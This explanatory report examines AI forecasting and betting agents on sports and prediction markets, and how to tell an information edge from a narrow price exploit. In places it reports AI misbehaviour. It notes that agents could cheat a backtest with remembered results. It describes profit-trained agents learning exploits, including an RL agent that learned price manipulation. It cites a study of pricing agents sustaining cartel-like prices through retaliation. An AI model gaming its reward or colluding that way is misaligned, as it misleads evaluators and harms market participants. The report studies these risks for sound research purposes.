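The agents could also have cheated, since the season was over before their training data ended. In one run, GPT-5.4 wrote that Manchester City had won that opening match 3–0, but it still followed its statistical model as instructed. Grady and colleagues describe a less obvious way to use such knowledge. The season had unusually many goals and only 82 draws, compared with a historical average of 97, so an agent with this information could lower its draw forecasts and bet against draws all season. Its stated strategy would look reasonable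 even though it exploited the results of a single season. The researchers saw no sign of this, and the agents' losses make it unlikely.

People did somewhat better. A quantitative modeller with a week to prepare made 5.1%, although on only 39 bets. Grady and colleagues also tried a price-only rule that staked 5% of the bankroll on every favourite, but they did not include its return in their table. A bias in the odds would have to be large to be profitable, because it must first cover the bookmaker's margin, as at a racetrack.

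When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 their checklist of good betting practice, its average loss over three runs shrank to 0.7%, so the models may have been capable of better results than they got. All the runs used the same season, so they provide much less evidence than 25 separate seasons would.

### The favourites rule at the World Cup

A price-only rule appears in the results of *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026). Before each of the tournament's 104 matches in June and July 2026, four models searched the web, gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and could bet up to $100 of virtual money. The Brier scores below add up the errors on all three outcomes, so they are higher than those for yes-or-no questions.

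| Forecaster | Brier score | Return | Share of bets against the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 0.4706 | +10.3% | 5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4729 | +8.0% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4828 | +3.7% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.4705 | −18.1% | 58% |
| Betting odds | 0.4688 | none | none |

Betting $100 on the favourite in every match would have made $1,041, or 10.0%. That is more money than any of the models made, and almost the same percentage return as Grok's. Grok bet on the favourite in 99 of the 104 matches, so its profit is very weak evidence of skill at predicting football.

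Claude Opus 4.8 forecast slightly better than Grok but lost the most. It mentioned the odds in every forecast, then bet against them more than half the time, and those bets lost 24%. The four models agreed on the most likely result in 92% of matches. Their returns differed mainly because of how they bet, so a profit reward would reflect differences in betting far more than differences in forecasting.

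The favourites rule may itself have profited by luck. Teams with about a 48% chance according to the odds won 62% of the time. Over 104 bets at these odds, a return of 10% is only about 1.4 standard errors above zero. A model trained on this tournament's profits would still have learned to back favourites.

### Trading on the exchanges

Exchange prices move all day, so a trader can sell before the outcome is known. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. All six lost money: GLM-4.7 lost 16.0%, a test version of Grok 4.20 20.0%, GPT-5.2 20.5%, Claude Opus 4.5 25.9%, Gemini 3 Pro 30.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast 30.8%.

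Zhang and colleagues treat account value as a measure of forecasting because, they say, "profitable trading requires accurate prediction". Gu and colleagues proved that it doesn't, and trading costs further weaken the link between account value and accuracy. The agents traded as often as every 15 minutes and closed more than half of their positions early. Suppose a taker buys at 50 cents and immediately sells back across a 3-cent spread. The spread costs 3 cents and the two fees cost about 3.5, so the taker loses 13% of the stake without making any forecasting error. An agent that trades a lot can lose a fifth of its money through such costs alone. Zhang and colleagues report no results for a random trader or a price-only rule, which would show how much of the loss came from costs.

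Weather contracts made up 71% to 97% of each model's settled positions. According to Le, Kalshi's weather prices tend to be too extreme in a contract's last two days, so a habit of backing favourites could have hurt the models. The published win rates, from 15.4% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 51.9% for Grok 4.20, can't show whether this happened without the prices the models paid.

The same models lost an average of only 1.1% on Polymarket over four weeks. They could choose their own markets there and made far fewer trades. Grok 4.1 Fast made none. Zhang and colleagues also tested four newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with simulated money, but for only three days.

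*PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) compared OpenAI's small GPT-4.1 nano with trading programs given no information about the events themselves. It replayed four Kalshi events from January 2026, covering Bitcoin, New York weather and two American football contests. GPT-4.1 nano lost 2.77%. A random trader lost 0.13%, mostly because it traded so little. A rule that bought when a price fell unusually far below its recent average and sold when it rose unusually far above it gained 1.67%. Nearly all of that gain came from the Bitcoin event, so the result is weak evidence that the rule works, but it shows that a rule based only on prices can beat a language model in a small test.

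### An agent that looked for overpriced longshots

The clearest case of an AI system using the favourite-longshot bias comes from a design choice, not from training. Wang and colleagues built Raven-Agent, a Polymarket trading system that can use different language models as its forecaster. Its screening notes from one day in March 2026 include an instruction to prefer prices that "visibly exhibit longshot-bias-style features". The three bets it recommended that day were all No bets, against oil reaching $100, Bitcoin falling to $65,000 and Benjamin Netanyahu leaving office by June. A later snapshot of its account shows seven open positions, all No bets.

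In a July 2026 paper, researchers replayed the system's past decisions under different betting rules. Betting $10 on every forecast that showed an advantage lost 10.7%. Betting in proportion to the claimed advantage lost 55.5%, so the system was most wrong when it disagreed most with the market. The full system filtered out weak candidates and sized the remaining 42 bets at a quarter of the Kelly amount, within limits. It gained 15.9%, with a 95% interval from 3.8% to 30.0%.

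Its forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than answering 50% every time. The profit therefore came from choosing and sizing the bets. With equal stakes, the same 42 bets lost 4.7%. A larger set of 132 equal bets gained 5.9%, but the interval, −4.5% to 16.1%, includes zero. The researchers did not test buying No in every market that passed the screen, which would show whether the language model contributed anything.

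The oil bet shows how a rule about longshots can be misapplied. Yes cost about 65 cents, so traders thought oil would probably reach $100. Raven-Agent put the chance at 18%, partly by allowing for a "longshot and narrative premium". A longshot premium is the overpricing of unlikely events, but Yes was the favourite here.

### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have trained a language model on betting profit and then tested whether it learned the favourite-longshot bias. Turtel and colleagues used event contracts but rewarded accuracy and hid the price. Li rewarded profit but used stocks, which have no fixed payout to compare with a probability. The betting benchmarks include prices but don't train the models. KellyBench includes three earlier seasons for training with its log-wealth reward, but one season costs about $2,000 with a model like GPT-5.4, so training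 on them would be expensive.

The closest result comes from an agent that doesn't use language. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) describes a simulated market in which trades move the price. An agent rewarded for profit learned to make money from round trips, buying and selling the same amount, without an explicit model of how trades affected prices. A profit reward can therefore lead an agent to an exploit that doesn't require estimating what an asset is worth. But the simulated market was designed to contain this opportunity, and the agent had no prior knowledge that might have led it to a different strategy.

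A direct test could keep the price fixed and vary how often the events happen. A developer could collect thousands of resolved contracts that cost 10 cents and make three training sets from them, leaving out some Yes or No contracts so that 5% resolved Yes in the first set, 10% in the second and 15% in the third. Longshots would then be overpriced in the first set, fairly priced in the second and underpriced in the third, while the questions and prices would be much the same in all three. The developer would train separate copies of one model on each set to optimize the Brier score, one-share profit or log wealth.

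All the copies would then bet on the same new 10-cent contracts. The developer would record which side each copy bought and wouldn't need to wait for the outcomes. This measure is much less noisy than profit. If one copy bought No on 95% of 1,000 contracts and another on 75%, the 20-point difference would have a standard error of about 1.5 points.

If the copies trained on overpriced longshots bought No more often than those trained on fair prices, the pricing error would have caused the habit. The copies trained on underpriced longshots would help to separate other causes, because buying Yes is profitable there. If they still learned to buy No, the habit would come from pretraining or from a distorted reward, such as the one GRPO's division creates.

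Some of the new contracts should also have strong evidence that the event will happen. A model that has learned only the price rule would still buy No on those, while one that has learned both the bias and something about events would switch to Yes.

The experiment looks feasible. In the overpriced set, buying No earns 5 cents on average with a standard deviation of 22 cents, so the average profit equals its standard error after 19 bets. The training runs by Turtel and colleagues took about three days on eight processors. Nine such runs would cover every combination of reward and training set once, and repeating them would show how much the results vary by chance.

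A follow-up with real prices should start with Polymarket's busiest markets. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe divided contracts into four groups by how much they had already been traded, and found the strongest bias in the busiest group, where longshots lost 28.7% and favourites gained 1.3%. Developers have good reason to train on busy markets, since their prices are more reliable and easier to trade at, but this may also give a profit-trained model more of the bias to learn.

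## Telling an information edge from a narrow exploit

A developer who already has a profitable model can't change the prices it trained on, but can examine the model and its record of bets. People usually ask whether the model has a "real edge". That question combines three others: whether the profit is more than luck, whether it comes from knowledge of events, and whether it will last.

On Kalshi, buyers of cheap contracts lost money too consistently for luck to explain, and racetrack bettors were making the same mistake in 1949. Yet a trader can take the other side without knowing anything about the event. The trading agent that Gu and colleagues ran did need knowledge for its profitable bet on the US oil reserve, but the same opportunity may never come up again.

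A developer needs a long record to rule out luck, and results from later markets to tell whether a profit lasts. But they can use the existing record and a few experiments on the model to investigate whether the profit comes from knowledge.

### Splitting a profit into two parts

Suppose the developer sorts contracts into classes with the same price, subject and time left. Let h be the share of contracts in a class that pay out. As before, q is the price and π is the true chance of the particular event. The expected profit on a Yes share is then:

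π − q = (h − q) + (π − h)

For a No share, both brackets change sign. The first bracket is the pricing error of the whole class. It measures the narrow exploit, because a trader would earn this much on average by buying the same side of a random contract from that class. The second bracket is the difference between this event and the others in its class. It averages zero for a trader who picks contracts from the class at random, so a positive average over a model's bets is an information edge.

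The informed forecaster from the start of the report earns 5.2 cents per contract. On each of its 900 No shares, it gains 2 cents from the pricing error and another 2 because it picked events with a 1% chance in a class that averages 3%. On each of its 100 Yes shares, it loses 2 cents to the pricing error and gains 18 from its information. On average, 1.6 cents per contract come from exploiting the pricing error and 3.6 from information. The price-only rule gets all of its 2 cents per contract from the exploit.

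Log wealth splits in a similar way. Kelly showed that at fair odds, as Grady and colleagues recount, the growth a bettor gains from extra information equals the mutual information between that information and the outcome, which measures how much one reveals about the other. When the odds are biased, a Kelly bettor who knows π also gains from the bias:

expected growth = average of D(h, q) + average of D(π, h)

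D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence used earlier. The second term makes up 87% of the informed forecaster's growth, compared with 69% of its one-share profit.

Whether an edge counts as information or a narrow exploit depends on how finely the developer sorts contracts into classes. Le found that Kalshi's 75-cent contracts were too cheap in politics and too expensive in weather. If one class held every contract at 75 cents, a model that bought the political ones and bet against the weather ones would appear to have an information edge. At the other extreme, a class containing only one event leaves no room for an information edge, because h equals π. A reasonable compromise is to define classes by price, subject and time left, and to count an edge as information if it requires reading about the particular event.

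### Hard cases

The favourite-longshot bias has lasted since 1949, but a trader can exploit it without knowing anything about individual events. Someone who bets against longshots has learned how often they win as a class, which doesn't distinguish one contract from another. The bias may still reflect what other people know. *Noise, Information and the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2005) traces the racetrack bias to bettors who have private information but place their bets without knowing the final odds. If there is enough private information, a horse that attracts a lot of money is more likely to win than its final odds suggest. A trader who backs favourites there profits from information that others gathered, but applies only a rule about odds.

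A bettor who understands other bettors is harder to classify. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) groups the traders in Kalshi's election markets by activity. After fees, those who made exactly one trade lost 55.9% of the money they traded, while those who made more than 5,000 trades gained 1.5%. The paper likens a single trade to a vote cast with money. A trader who bets against every popular candidate, on the theory that supporters overpay, is applying a rule to a class of contracts.

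But suppose the trader notices that a viral video has just sent one candidate's supporters to a single contract. That contract now differs from others at the same price, so the profit from betting against it falls into the second bracket. The profit would count as an information edge in the statistics, but it doesn't meet the definition, which requires knowledge of the event, because the trader has learned only about the crowd, not the election.

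A maker can profit without any view of the outcome. If the best bid for Yes is 4 cents and the best offer is 6, a maker who posts both and finds takers for both makes a certain 2 cents. This is payment for offering to trade, so it belongs in neither bracket. To exclude it, the developer can set q to the midpoint, here 5 cents, and separately record how much better the maker's price is. If the maker buys No at 94 cents when the event has a 3% chance, the average profit is 3 cents, of which 1 comes from the spread and 2 from the pricing error.

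Makers need knowledge mainly to avoid bad trades, because a taker with fresh news will accept any offer that the news has made out of date. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) reports that a tiny group of makers provides the vast majority of Polymarket's liquidity. The profits of the largest accounts there may therefore come from a mixture of spread, bias and knowledge that can't be separated using the totals.

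William Benter's horse-racing model shows that heavy use of the price is compatible with an information edge. Benter, who bet in Hong Kong, estimated each horse's chance from facts about the horses and then combined it with the chance implied by the public's bets. Benter (2008), in *Computer Based Horse Race Handicapping and Wagering Systems*, describes a logit-based method for doing this. The standard formula is:

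combined chance = (pᶜ × qᵇ) / (sum of pᶜ × qᵇ over all horses in the race)

Here p is the model's own estimate, q is the public's, and the bettor fits the weights c and b to past races. If c is zero, the formula only corrects the odds, and a b above 1 corrects the favourite-longshot bias. If c is above zero, the model's estimates add information that the odds lack. The two Hong Kong studies that Snowberg and Wolfers cite found no favourite-longshot bias, so Benter's profits probably didn't come from a rule about longshots. An information edge, which Benter measured against the odds, is the better explanation.

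### Two agents with the same return

A hypothetical exchange lists 10,000 contracts of the same class at 40 cents each, and 37% of them pay out. Trading is free, and because the figures are long-run averages, luck doesn't affect them.

The price agent forecasts 37% for every contract and buys No at 60 cents. It wins 63% of its bets and earns an average of 3 cents a share, a return of 5%.

The news agent uses the market price as its forecast unless it finds news that favours the event. It finds such news for 2,000 contracts, raises its forecast from 40% to 42% and buys Yes at 40 cents. The forecast is correct, in that 42% of these contracts resolve Yes, so the agent earns an average of 2 cents a share, also a 5% return.

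The price agent's 3 cents come entirely from the pricing error. The news agent's knowledge earns 5 cents a share, but the agent loses 3 of those cents by buying the overpriced side. A real developer doesn't know the true chances, so they have to find this difference through tests.

### Comparing the bets with a price-only rule

Comparing each agent's return with that of the best price-only rule, fitted to earlier contracts, can miss an information edge. Here the best rule is to buy No, which returns 5%. Both agents earn the same 5%, so the comparison wrongly suggests that neither has an edge. It is still useful in practice, since a developer may not want to pay for research that earns no more than a free rule.

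A test for knowledge should compare the agent with a trader who buys the same side at the same prices but picks contracts at random. Buying Yes on 2,000 of these contracts at random would lose 3 cents a share, whereas the news agent gains 2 cents. Buying No at random would earn as much as the price agent does.

The same comparison can suggest that a model has useful information even when it loses money. In *JockeyBench*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) had 29 AI models forecast 324 Japanese horse races and calculated what equal bets on each model's top pick would have returned. All 29 lost money on average, partly because the track kept about 20% of the stakes. Backing the market favourite in every race would have lost 19.4%, and 18 of the models lost less, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which lost 7.8%. However, a few winning bets can decide the result over 324 races, and backing the favourite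 is a crude benchmark, since a rule fitted to earlier Japanese races might have lost less.

A benchmark can also be too flexible. If the developer fits separate rules for dozens of subjects, prices and dates, many of those rules will fit noise and do badly on new contracts, and the agent will look knowledgeable only because its benchmark is poor.

If a system keeps its forecasts separate from its betting rules, the developer can test how much the forecasts contribute by replacing only them. Raven-Agent, the trading system that Wang and colleagues built, would suit this test because its language model can't override the betting rules. The developer could feed those rules forecasts from a formula that uses only the price, and any profit that disappeared would be the language model's contribution.

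### Splitting profit by price and side

Each class of contracts is either overpriced or underpriced, so a price-only rule can profit from buying Yes or from buying No, but not from both. Unless it is lucky, a model must be using more than price if it profits on both sides within one class or, like the news agent, only on the side where random buyers lose. A model that profits only on the favourable side needs a closer look, because its picks may still win more often than random ones.

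Wide price bands can produce a false positive. On Polymarket, contracts somewhat below 50 cents tended to be overpriced and those somewhat above it underpriced. If a developer puts everything from 35 to 65 cents in one band, a price-only rule will seem to profit on both sides. Narrower bands avoid this but contain fewer bets, so some will show a profit by chance.

### Splitting the score gap

The model's forecasts contain more evidence than its bets do. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, describe a benchmark that scores forecasts of Polymarket questions against the market price. They prefer this to measuring profit because profit also depends on the timing and size of bets. Their main measure, which they call Alpha, is the score gap under the Brier score. Murphy's formula, applied to both the model and the market, splits it in two:

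score gap = (model's resolution − market's resolution) + (market's miscalibration − model's miscalibration)

Uncertainty cancels because both forecast the same events. The first bracket is the resolution gain and the second is the calibration gain.

| Agent | Resolution gain | Calibration gain | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price agent | 0 | +0.00090 | +0.00090 |
| News agent | +0.00063 | −0.00055 | +0.00008 |

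The price agent's score gap is about eleven times the news agent's, although the price agent doesn't distinguish one event from another. The news agent gains resolution but loses most of the benefit by repeating the overpriced 40% on the 8,000 contracts for which it found no news.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov argue that a model that keeps a positive score gap over many rounds very probably has an information edge. This follows if market prices are well calibrated, which they assume is approximately true. But in a biased market, a rule that uses only the market price can keep a positive score gap for as long as the bias lasts.

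The split can mislead in small samples. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov had no live results, so they simulated five agents that made about 350 forecasts each. They named the agents after real AI models, but the results don't measure those models. Three of the agents based their forecasts on the true probabilities. One of them had a score gap of 0.0034, of which 0.0028 was calibration gain, so it looked as if it had mostly corrected the price. But with 350 forecasts in ten groups, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show a miscalibration of about 0.005 by chance, more than the whole score gap.

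The grouping can also make resolution look better than it is. Le's steepest slope for Kalshi politics turns prices of 75 and 78 cents into chances of about 88% and 91%. If the developer groups forecasts by tens of percentage points, the two prices fall in the same group but the corrected forecasts fall in different ones, so a rule that only recalibrates the price appears to separate events better. To avoid this, the developer can first group contracts by price and then check whether the model separates the contracts within each group.

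### Regressing outcomes on the price and the forecast

Benter's formula can also serve as a test. For a contract that pays out on Yes or No, it becomes a regression:

logit(chance that y = 1) = a + b × logit(q) + c × logit(p)

The terms a and b let the regression correct the price. If c is clearly above zero, the forecast adds information beyond the corrected price.

Some versions of this test don't correct the price first. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on a forecasting system that searches the web, blends the system's forecast with the price using weights that add up to 1. On questions from liquid markets, the price had a Brier score of 0.111 and the system 0.126. The best blend gave the system about a third of the weight (95% interval: 12% to 47%) and scored 0.106. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) also reports a gain from combining forecasts with prices, in markets on whether companies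 will mention particular words on earnings calls.

However, a useful blend doesn't prove that a forecaster has knowledge. The price agent would get all the weight in such a blend, because its 37% is right and the market's 40% is wrong. Recalibration is a less likely explanation for the web-searching system, because that system scored worse than the price, and a forecaster that merely corrected the price would usually score better.

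Even the full regression can go wrong if the bias isn't a straight line on the logit scale. A model that forecasts 0% below 10 cents and repeats the price everywhere else uses nothing but the price. If the market's bias also changes around 10 cents, the forecast can improve the fit and c will be positive. Comparing each contract only with its own class removes the problem:

y − h = c × (p − m)

m is the model's average forecast for the class. The price agent gives every contract in the class the same forecast, so p − m is always zero and the forecast can't explain any differences between outcomes. For contracts with favourable news, the news agent's forecasts are 1.6 points above their class average and payouts are 5 points above theirs. For the rest, forecasts are 0.4 points below average and payouts are 1.25 points below. Both comparisons give a c of about 3.1. A positive c means that the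 agent's forecasts carry information about which contracts in the class pay more, and a c above 1 means that the agent changes its forecasts too little when it finds news.

### Hiding the price

A model can't directly apply a rule to a price it can't see. *AIA Forecaster* tested the same language model on market questions from the ForecastBench benchmark, with and without web search, and with the price shown or hidden. To hide the price, the researchers blocked the websites of the largest prediction markets.

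| Forecaster | Brier score, price hidden | Brier score, price shown |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Language model with search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

The market price alone scored 0.096. Without search, the model did worse than the price even when it was shown the price, so it would have scored better by copying it. With search, it beat the price without seeing it, which is good evidence that it had learned something about the events. Hindsight could explain a small part of that result, because the researchers estimate that about 1.65% of search results revealed later information. In a live test in August 2025, which avoided this problem, the system scored 0.100 with the price hidden, compared with 0.111 for the market, but only 64 questions had resolved, too few to establish a difference.

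*AIA Forecaster* warns that showing prices can mask differences in forecasting ability, though its own results show little masking. Search improved the score by 0.031 with the price hidden and by 0.028 with it shown. The masking was clearer in horse racing, where every model Xie and colleagues tested converged on the market price when shown the odds, and the benchmark could no longer distinguish between them.

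Hiding the price may not expose an exploit, though. If the price agent has learned to answer 37% to questions of this kind, it will give the same answer without the price, buy No on every contract and still return 5%. The developer should ignore the profit from the hidden-price forecasts and check whether they give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

Profit can also make a knowledgeable model look bad. Besides equal bets on every race, Xie and colleagues simulated betting only when the model's forecast was high enough to make the odds attractive. This selects the races in which the model is too optimistic (the winner's curse). Over all races, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave its top picks an average chance of 17.9%, and 22.1% of them won. It gave the picks that triggered a bet an average chance of 17.5%, but only 7.2% of them won. A model that had seen the odds could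 have treated a large disagreement with them as a warning about its own forecast.

### When the records look the same

Sometimes two policies produce the same record and only an experiment can tell them apart. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) studies this problem in AI agents that set prices for two competing firms. When both firms keep prices high, each may be ready to punish the other for a price cut, or may charge a high price out of habit.

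In one experiment, researchers used reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen model against two kinds of scripted rival. One rival copied the agent's last price, and the other often undercut it. Each trained agent then played against a copy of itself. In the main comparison, both pairs charged about twice their costs and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. Regressing one agent's price on the other's previous price couldn't distinguish the two pairs, because the prices hardly moved.

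Tran and Yu then copied the running market, including the random seeds for the models' future answers, and forced one firm in the copy to cut its price by 10% for one period. The two pairs had the same prices and profits before the cut, but their agents responded differently. The agent trained against the copying rival ignored the cut, so the cut was profitable. The agent trained against the undercutting rival matched it in full, and the firm that cut first lost money. The result was not reliable, as only four of nine training runs against the undercutting rival produced agents that kept prices high and made a 10% cut unprofitable.

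The researchers also multiplied every price by ten, which should leave a sensible strategy unchanged apart from the units. An agent trained against copies of itself had learned to charge half a currency unit above cost. It still added half a unit after the change, when that was only about a tenth of a competitive markup. The agent had learned a fixed markup, which looked like competitive pricing in the original currency.

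### Changing the price or the news

A forecasting model is easier to test this way than a pricing agent because the developer can rerun a question with one detail changed, without needing a rival to respond. Suppose the developer changes the displayed price of a contract with favourable news from 40 to 70 cents. If the price agent has learned to back favourites, it switches from No to Yes. The news agent raises its forecast from 42% to perhaps 72% and keeps buying Yes.

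Both forecasts move with the price, but that alone doesn't indicate an exploit, because the price reflects what other traders know and a good forecaster should take it into account. The developer can learn more by keeping the price at 40 cents and removing the news. The news agent then returns to 40% and stops buying, while the price agent still buys No. If the developer adds strong evidence that the event will happen, such as an official announcement, a model that keeps buying No is almost certainly ignoring the event.

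Another test is to change a contract that costs 5 cents and pays 1 dollar into one that costs 50 cents and pays 10 dollars. The odds are the same, so a model that bets differently on the second contract has learned a rule about the numbers in its prompt rather than the odds.

These experiments can create situations that never occur in a real market. A contract doesn't normally cost 5 cents after an official announcement that the event will happen, so the model may treat the prompt as a trick or reasonably infer that the announcement is false. Models can also copy numbers for no good reason. When Tran and Yu added a "reference price" to the prompt, 12 of the 19 trained policies followed it instead of the price they had learned. A forecast that follows the displayed price may therefore reflect similar copying rather than a judgement about the information behind that price.

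Smaller changes are safer, such as moving the price by a few cents or swapping the news between two real contracts with the same price and similar questions. Some runs should add irrelevant news of the same length, because a model may react to the amount of text rather than its content. A sensible reaction shows only that the news affects the bet. Checking whether the model reads the news correctly requires the outcomes, so the developer still needs the regression.

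Each version also needs several runs, because a single changed answer could easily be random variation. In Tran and Yu's checks, models the researchers ran themselves gave the same answers to unchanged copies of a market in 94% to 98% of calls, but models called through OpenAI's interface did so in only 23% to 45%.

A developer can check the tests by first running them on models whose behaviour is already known. Tran and Yu included agents instructed to punish price cuts, to check that their audit would detect them. For forecasting, one control could be a program that bets using only the price, and another a model that receives a useful hint about each outcome. If the tests can't separate those two, the developer can't learn much from running them on a trained model.

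Reading a model's explanations is not a good substitute for testing its behavior. In the pricing game, GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses, and it did retaliate when Tran and Yu forced a price cut. Open models mentioned them in up to 16% of responses but did not retaliate. A trained forecaster could likewise discuss the news at length but base its bet on the market price.

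### Questions without a market

The developer can score the model before and after profit training on questions that no exchange lists, such as whether a town council will approve a new bridge. These questions have no market price, so a rule about prices can't help the model answer them. If its returns rose but its scores on these questions didn't, it probably learned something about markets and little about events.

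Resolution is a better measure here than the Brier score, because habitually low forecasts get good Brier scores when most events don't happen. The test questions should also cover subjects similar to those in the training markets, since a model that learned a lot about elections may have learned nothing about bridges.

A good forecasting result doesn't establish an information edge either, because the market's odds may be more accurate. Xie and colleagues compared each forecaster's log score with that of a forecast giving every horse the same chance. GPT-6 Astra's score was better by 0.523 per race and the closing odds' score by 0.757, so the model's forecasts contained useful information about the horses, but much less than the odds did.

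This is also the test that can identify the trader who profits by noticing where a crowd of supporters has pushed up a price. That trader passes the regression by distinguishing between contracts at the same price, but has no special insight into questions nobody has bet on.

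## How long a betting record must be to show skill

A profitable record may be due to luck, which is especially hard to rule out when the bets are on favourites. Suppose "No" contracts cost 95 cents and win exactly 95% of the time, so nobody can expect to profit from them. A bettor with no skill still has a 36% chance of winning all of the first 20 bets and an 8% chance of winning all of the first 50. After 20 wins, the bettor has made $1 on $19 of stakes, and a single loss would erase 95 cents of that profit.

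This record looks even better when measured by the Sharpe ratio, which divides the average profit by the standard deviation of the profits. After 20 identical wins the standard deviation is zero, so the ratio is infinite. For longshot buyers, a short record can make a profitable strategy look bad. If 5-cent contracts win 7% of the time, buying them returns 40% on average, but the buyer has a 23% chance of losing all of the first 20 bets.

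### Counting the bets

The usual test compares the average profit with its standard error, which is the standard deviation of one bet divided by the square root of the number of bets. Three standard errors is a strict standard. If profits follow a bell curve, a bettor with no skill reaches it about once in 740 tries. The number of independent bets needed is:

bets = (3 × standard deviation ÷ average profit)²

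If longshots priced at 5 cents win 2% of the time, a bettor who buys No on them needs about 200 bets to reach that standard. If the longshots win 4% of the time, the bettor needs about 3,500.

These figures are too low because a record with few losses has a small standard deviation. A typical 200-bet record in the first case contains four losses, which puts its profit three standard errors above zero. A bettor who bought fairly priced contracts would have four or fewer losses about 2.6% of the time, nearly twenty times as often as three standard errors implies. A better method uses the standard deviation of a fairly priced contract, which is 21.8 cents.

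| How often 5-cent longshots win | Average profit on No | Bets needed, using the record's own standard deviation | Bets needed, using the fair-price standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 cents | 56 | 267 |
| 2% | 3 cents | 196 | 475 |
| 3% | 2 cents | 655 | 1,070 |
| 4% | 1 cent | 3,460 | 4,275 |

About half of bettors with a given advantage will fall short of three standard errors at these lengths. In the 2% case, a bettor needs about 660 bets instead of 475 to have an 80% chance of reaching that threshold. A model that bets on ten unrelated events a week would take eleven months to place 475 bets and more than eight years to place 4,275.

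A researcher who picks the winning side of 50-cent contracts 52% of the time needs about 5,600 bets to show skill. The return on a shorter record can depend on very few trades. For example, excluding the three best and three worst trades from the 26-day live pilot reduced its return from 80% to 24%.

### Related contracts

The formula assumes independent bets, but exchanges often list many contracts on the same event. Polymarket may ask whether something will happen by January, by February or by March. *Whether Is Not When* (2026), a study of Polymarket prices, treats such a set of deadlines as one ladder. A trader who buys No on ten deadlines loses all ten bets if the event happens before the first. A rough correction is:

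effective number of bets = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of bets, m is the number of contracts per event, and r is the correlation between profits on contracts for the same event. A thousand bets on 100 events, with ten contracts each and a correlation of 0.5, provide about as much evidence as 180 independent bets, or as 100 if the correlation is 1.

Contracts on rival candidates are an exception. Only one candidate can win, so a trader who buys one No share on each of ten candidates can lose at most one of those bets. The trader's total profit therefore varies less than it would across ten unrelated bets.

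Separate events can also share a cause. In the 2024 US election, traders who bought Trump contracts profited whether or not they overpaid, according to *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*. Someone who backed Trump nationally and in a dozen states won many bets mostly by being right about one thing.

A developer can estimate the uncertainty in a return by resampling whole events instead of individual contracts, with events that have an obvious common cause put in the same group. The choice of grouping can also change the return itself. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe weighted events equally, the average longshot return became positive.

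### Choosing the best of many rules

A developer who tests 1,000 worthless rules on separate sets of bets should expect the best one to show a profit about 3.2 standard errors above zero. That figure stays the same with longer records, but the false profit shrinks because the standard error does. On 50-cent contracts, the luckiest rule appears to earn about 16 cents a share with 100 bets per rule, but only about 1.6 cents with 10,000.

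Research on sports betting has had this problem for decades. *Efficient Spread Betting Markets* (Vandenbruaene, De Ceuster and Annaert, 2022) reviews 628 tests of simple betting rules, such as always backing the home team. In spread betting, a bet on the favourite wins only if the favourite wins by more than a set number of points, which gives each side about a 50% chance. A winning $11 bet earns a profit of $10, so a bettor following a rule must win 52.4% of bets to break even.

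The original researchers usually accepted a z-value of 1.96, meaning a result 1.96 standard errors from what chance predicts. About 31 of 628 worthless rules would pass that test, and none of the papers corrected for the number of rules. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed 5% error rate by the number of tests, would raise the threshold to 3.95. But that correction is too strict when the tests overlap, such as when one rule backs home underdogs with an 8.5-point head start and another backs those with 9.

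Vandenbruaene and colleagues therefore reduced the list to 85 tests with less overlap. Three correction methods all gave z-value thresholds of at least 3, so the researchers recommend requiring a value above 3. No rule was significantly profitable by that standard. But underdogs beat the spread more than half the time in 20 of 22 tests, so the bias may be real but too small to cover the bookmaker's cut.

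In *Short and long-term biases in European football pre-game betting markets*, Winkelmann, Ötting and Deutscher (2020) examined 25,564 matches over 14 seasons and reported strategies that made money over the whole period. They revised their conclusion in a retitled version, *Betting Market Inefficiencies in European Football* (2020), which added simulations of an efficient market, where the odds contain no exploitable errors. The real market had barely more inefficient periods than expected from the simulations.

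*Are Betting Markets Inefficient?* (Winkelmann, Ötting and colleagues, 2024) concludes that significant results in single seasons are likely even if the market is fully efficient. For example, 14 independent tests of a fair market at the 5% level have a 51% chance of producing at least one significant result. The paper's simulations also showed that small samples can make a biased market look efficient.

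### The deflated Sharpe ratio

In 2014 David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado proposed a correction for investors who choose the best of many strategies. Their deflated Sharpe ratio allows for the size of the search and for profits that don't follow a bell curve. It starts from this z-value:

z = (S − S₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − g₃S + (g₄ − 1)S²/4)

S is the Sharpe ratio per bet and T is the number of bets. S₀ is the Sharpe ratio that the best of the strategies tried would reach by luck alone. The skewness, g₃, is negative when losses are rare and large, and the kurtosis, g₄, is high when extreme results are common. The deflated Sharpe ratio is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and researchers often require it to be at least 95%.

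For the 200-bet record with four losses, S is 0.21, g₃ is −6.9 and g₄ is 48. If the developer tried only one rule, the correction for skewness and kurtosis lowers the z-value from 3.0 to 1.7, which gives a deflated Sharpe ratio of 96%. The ratio falls to 80% if the rule was the best of ten unrelated rules whose results differed only by luck, and to 45% if it was the best of 1,000.

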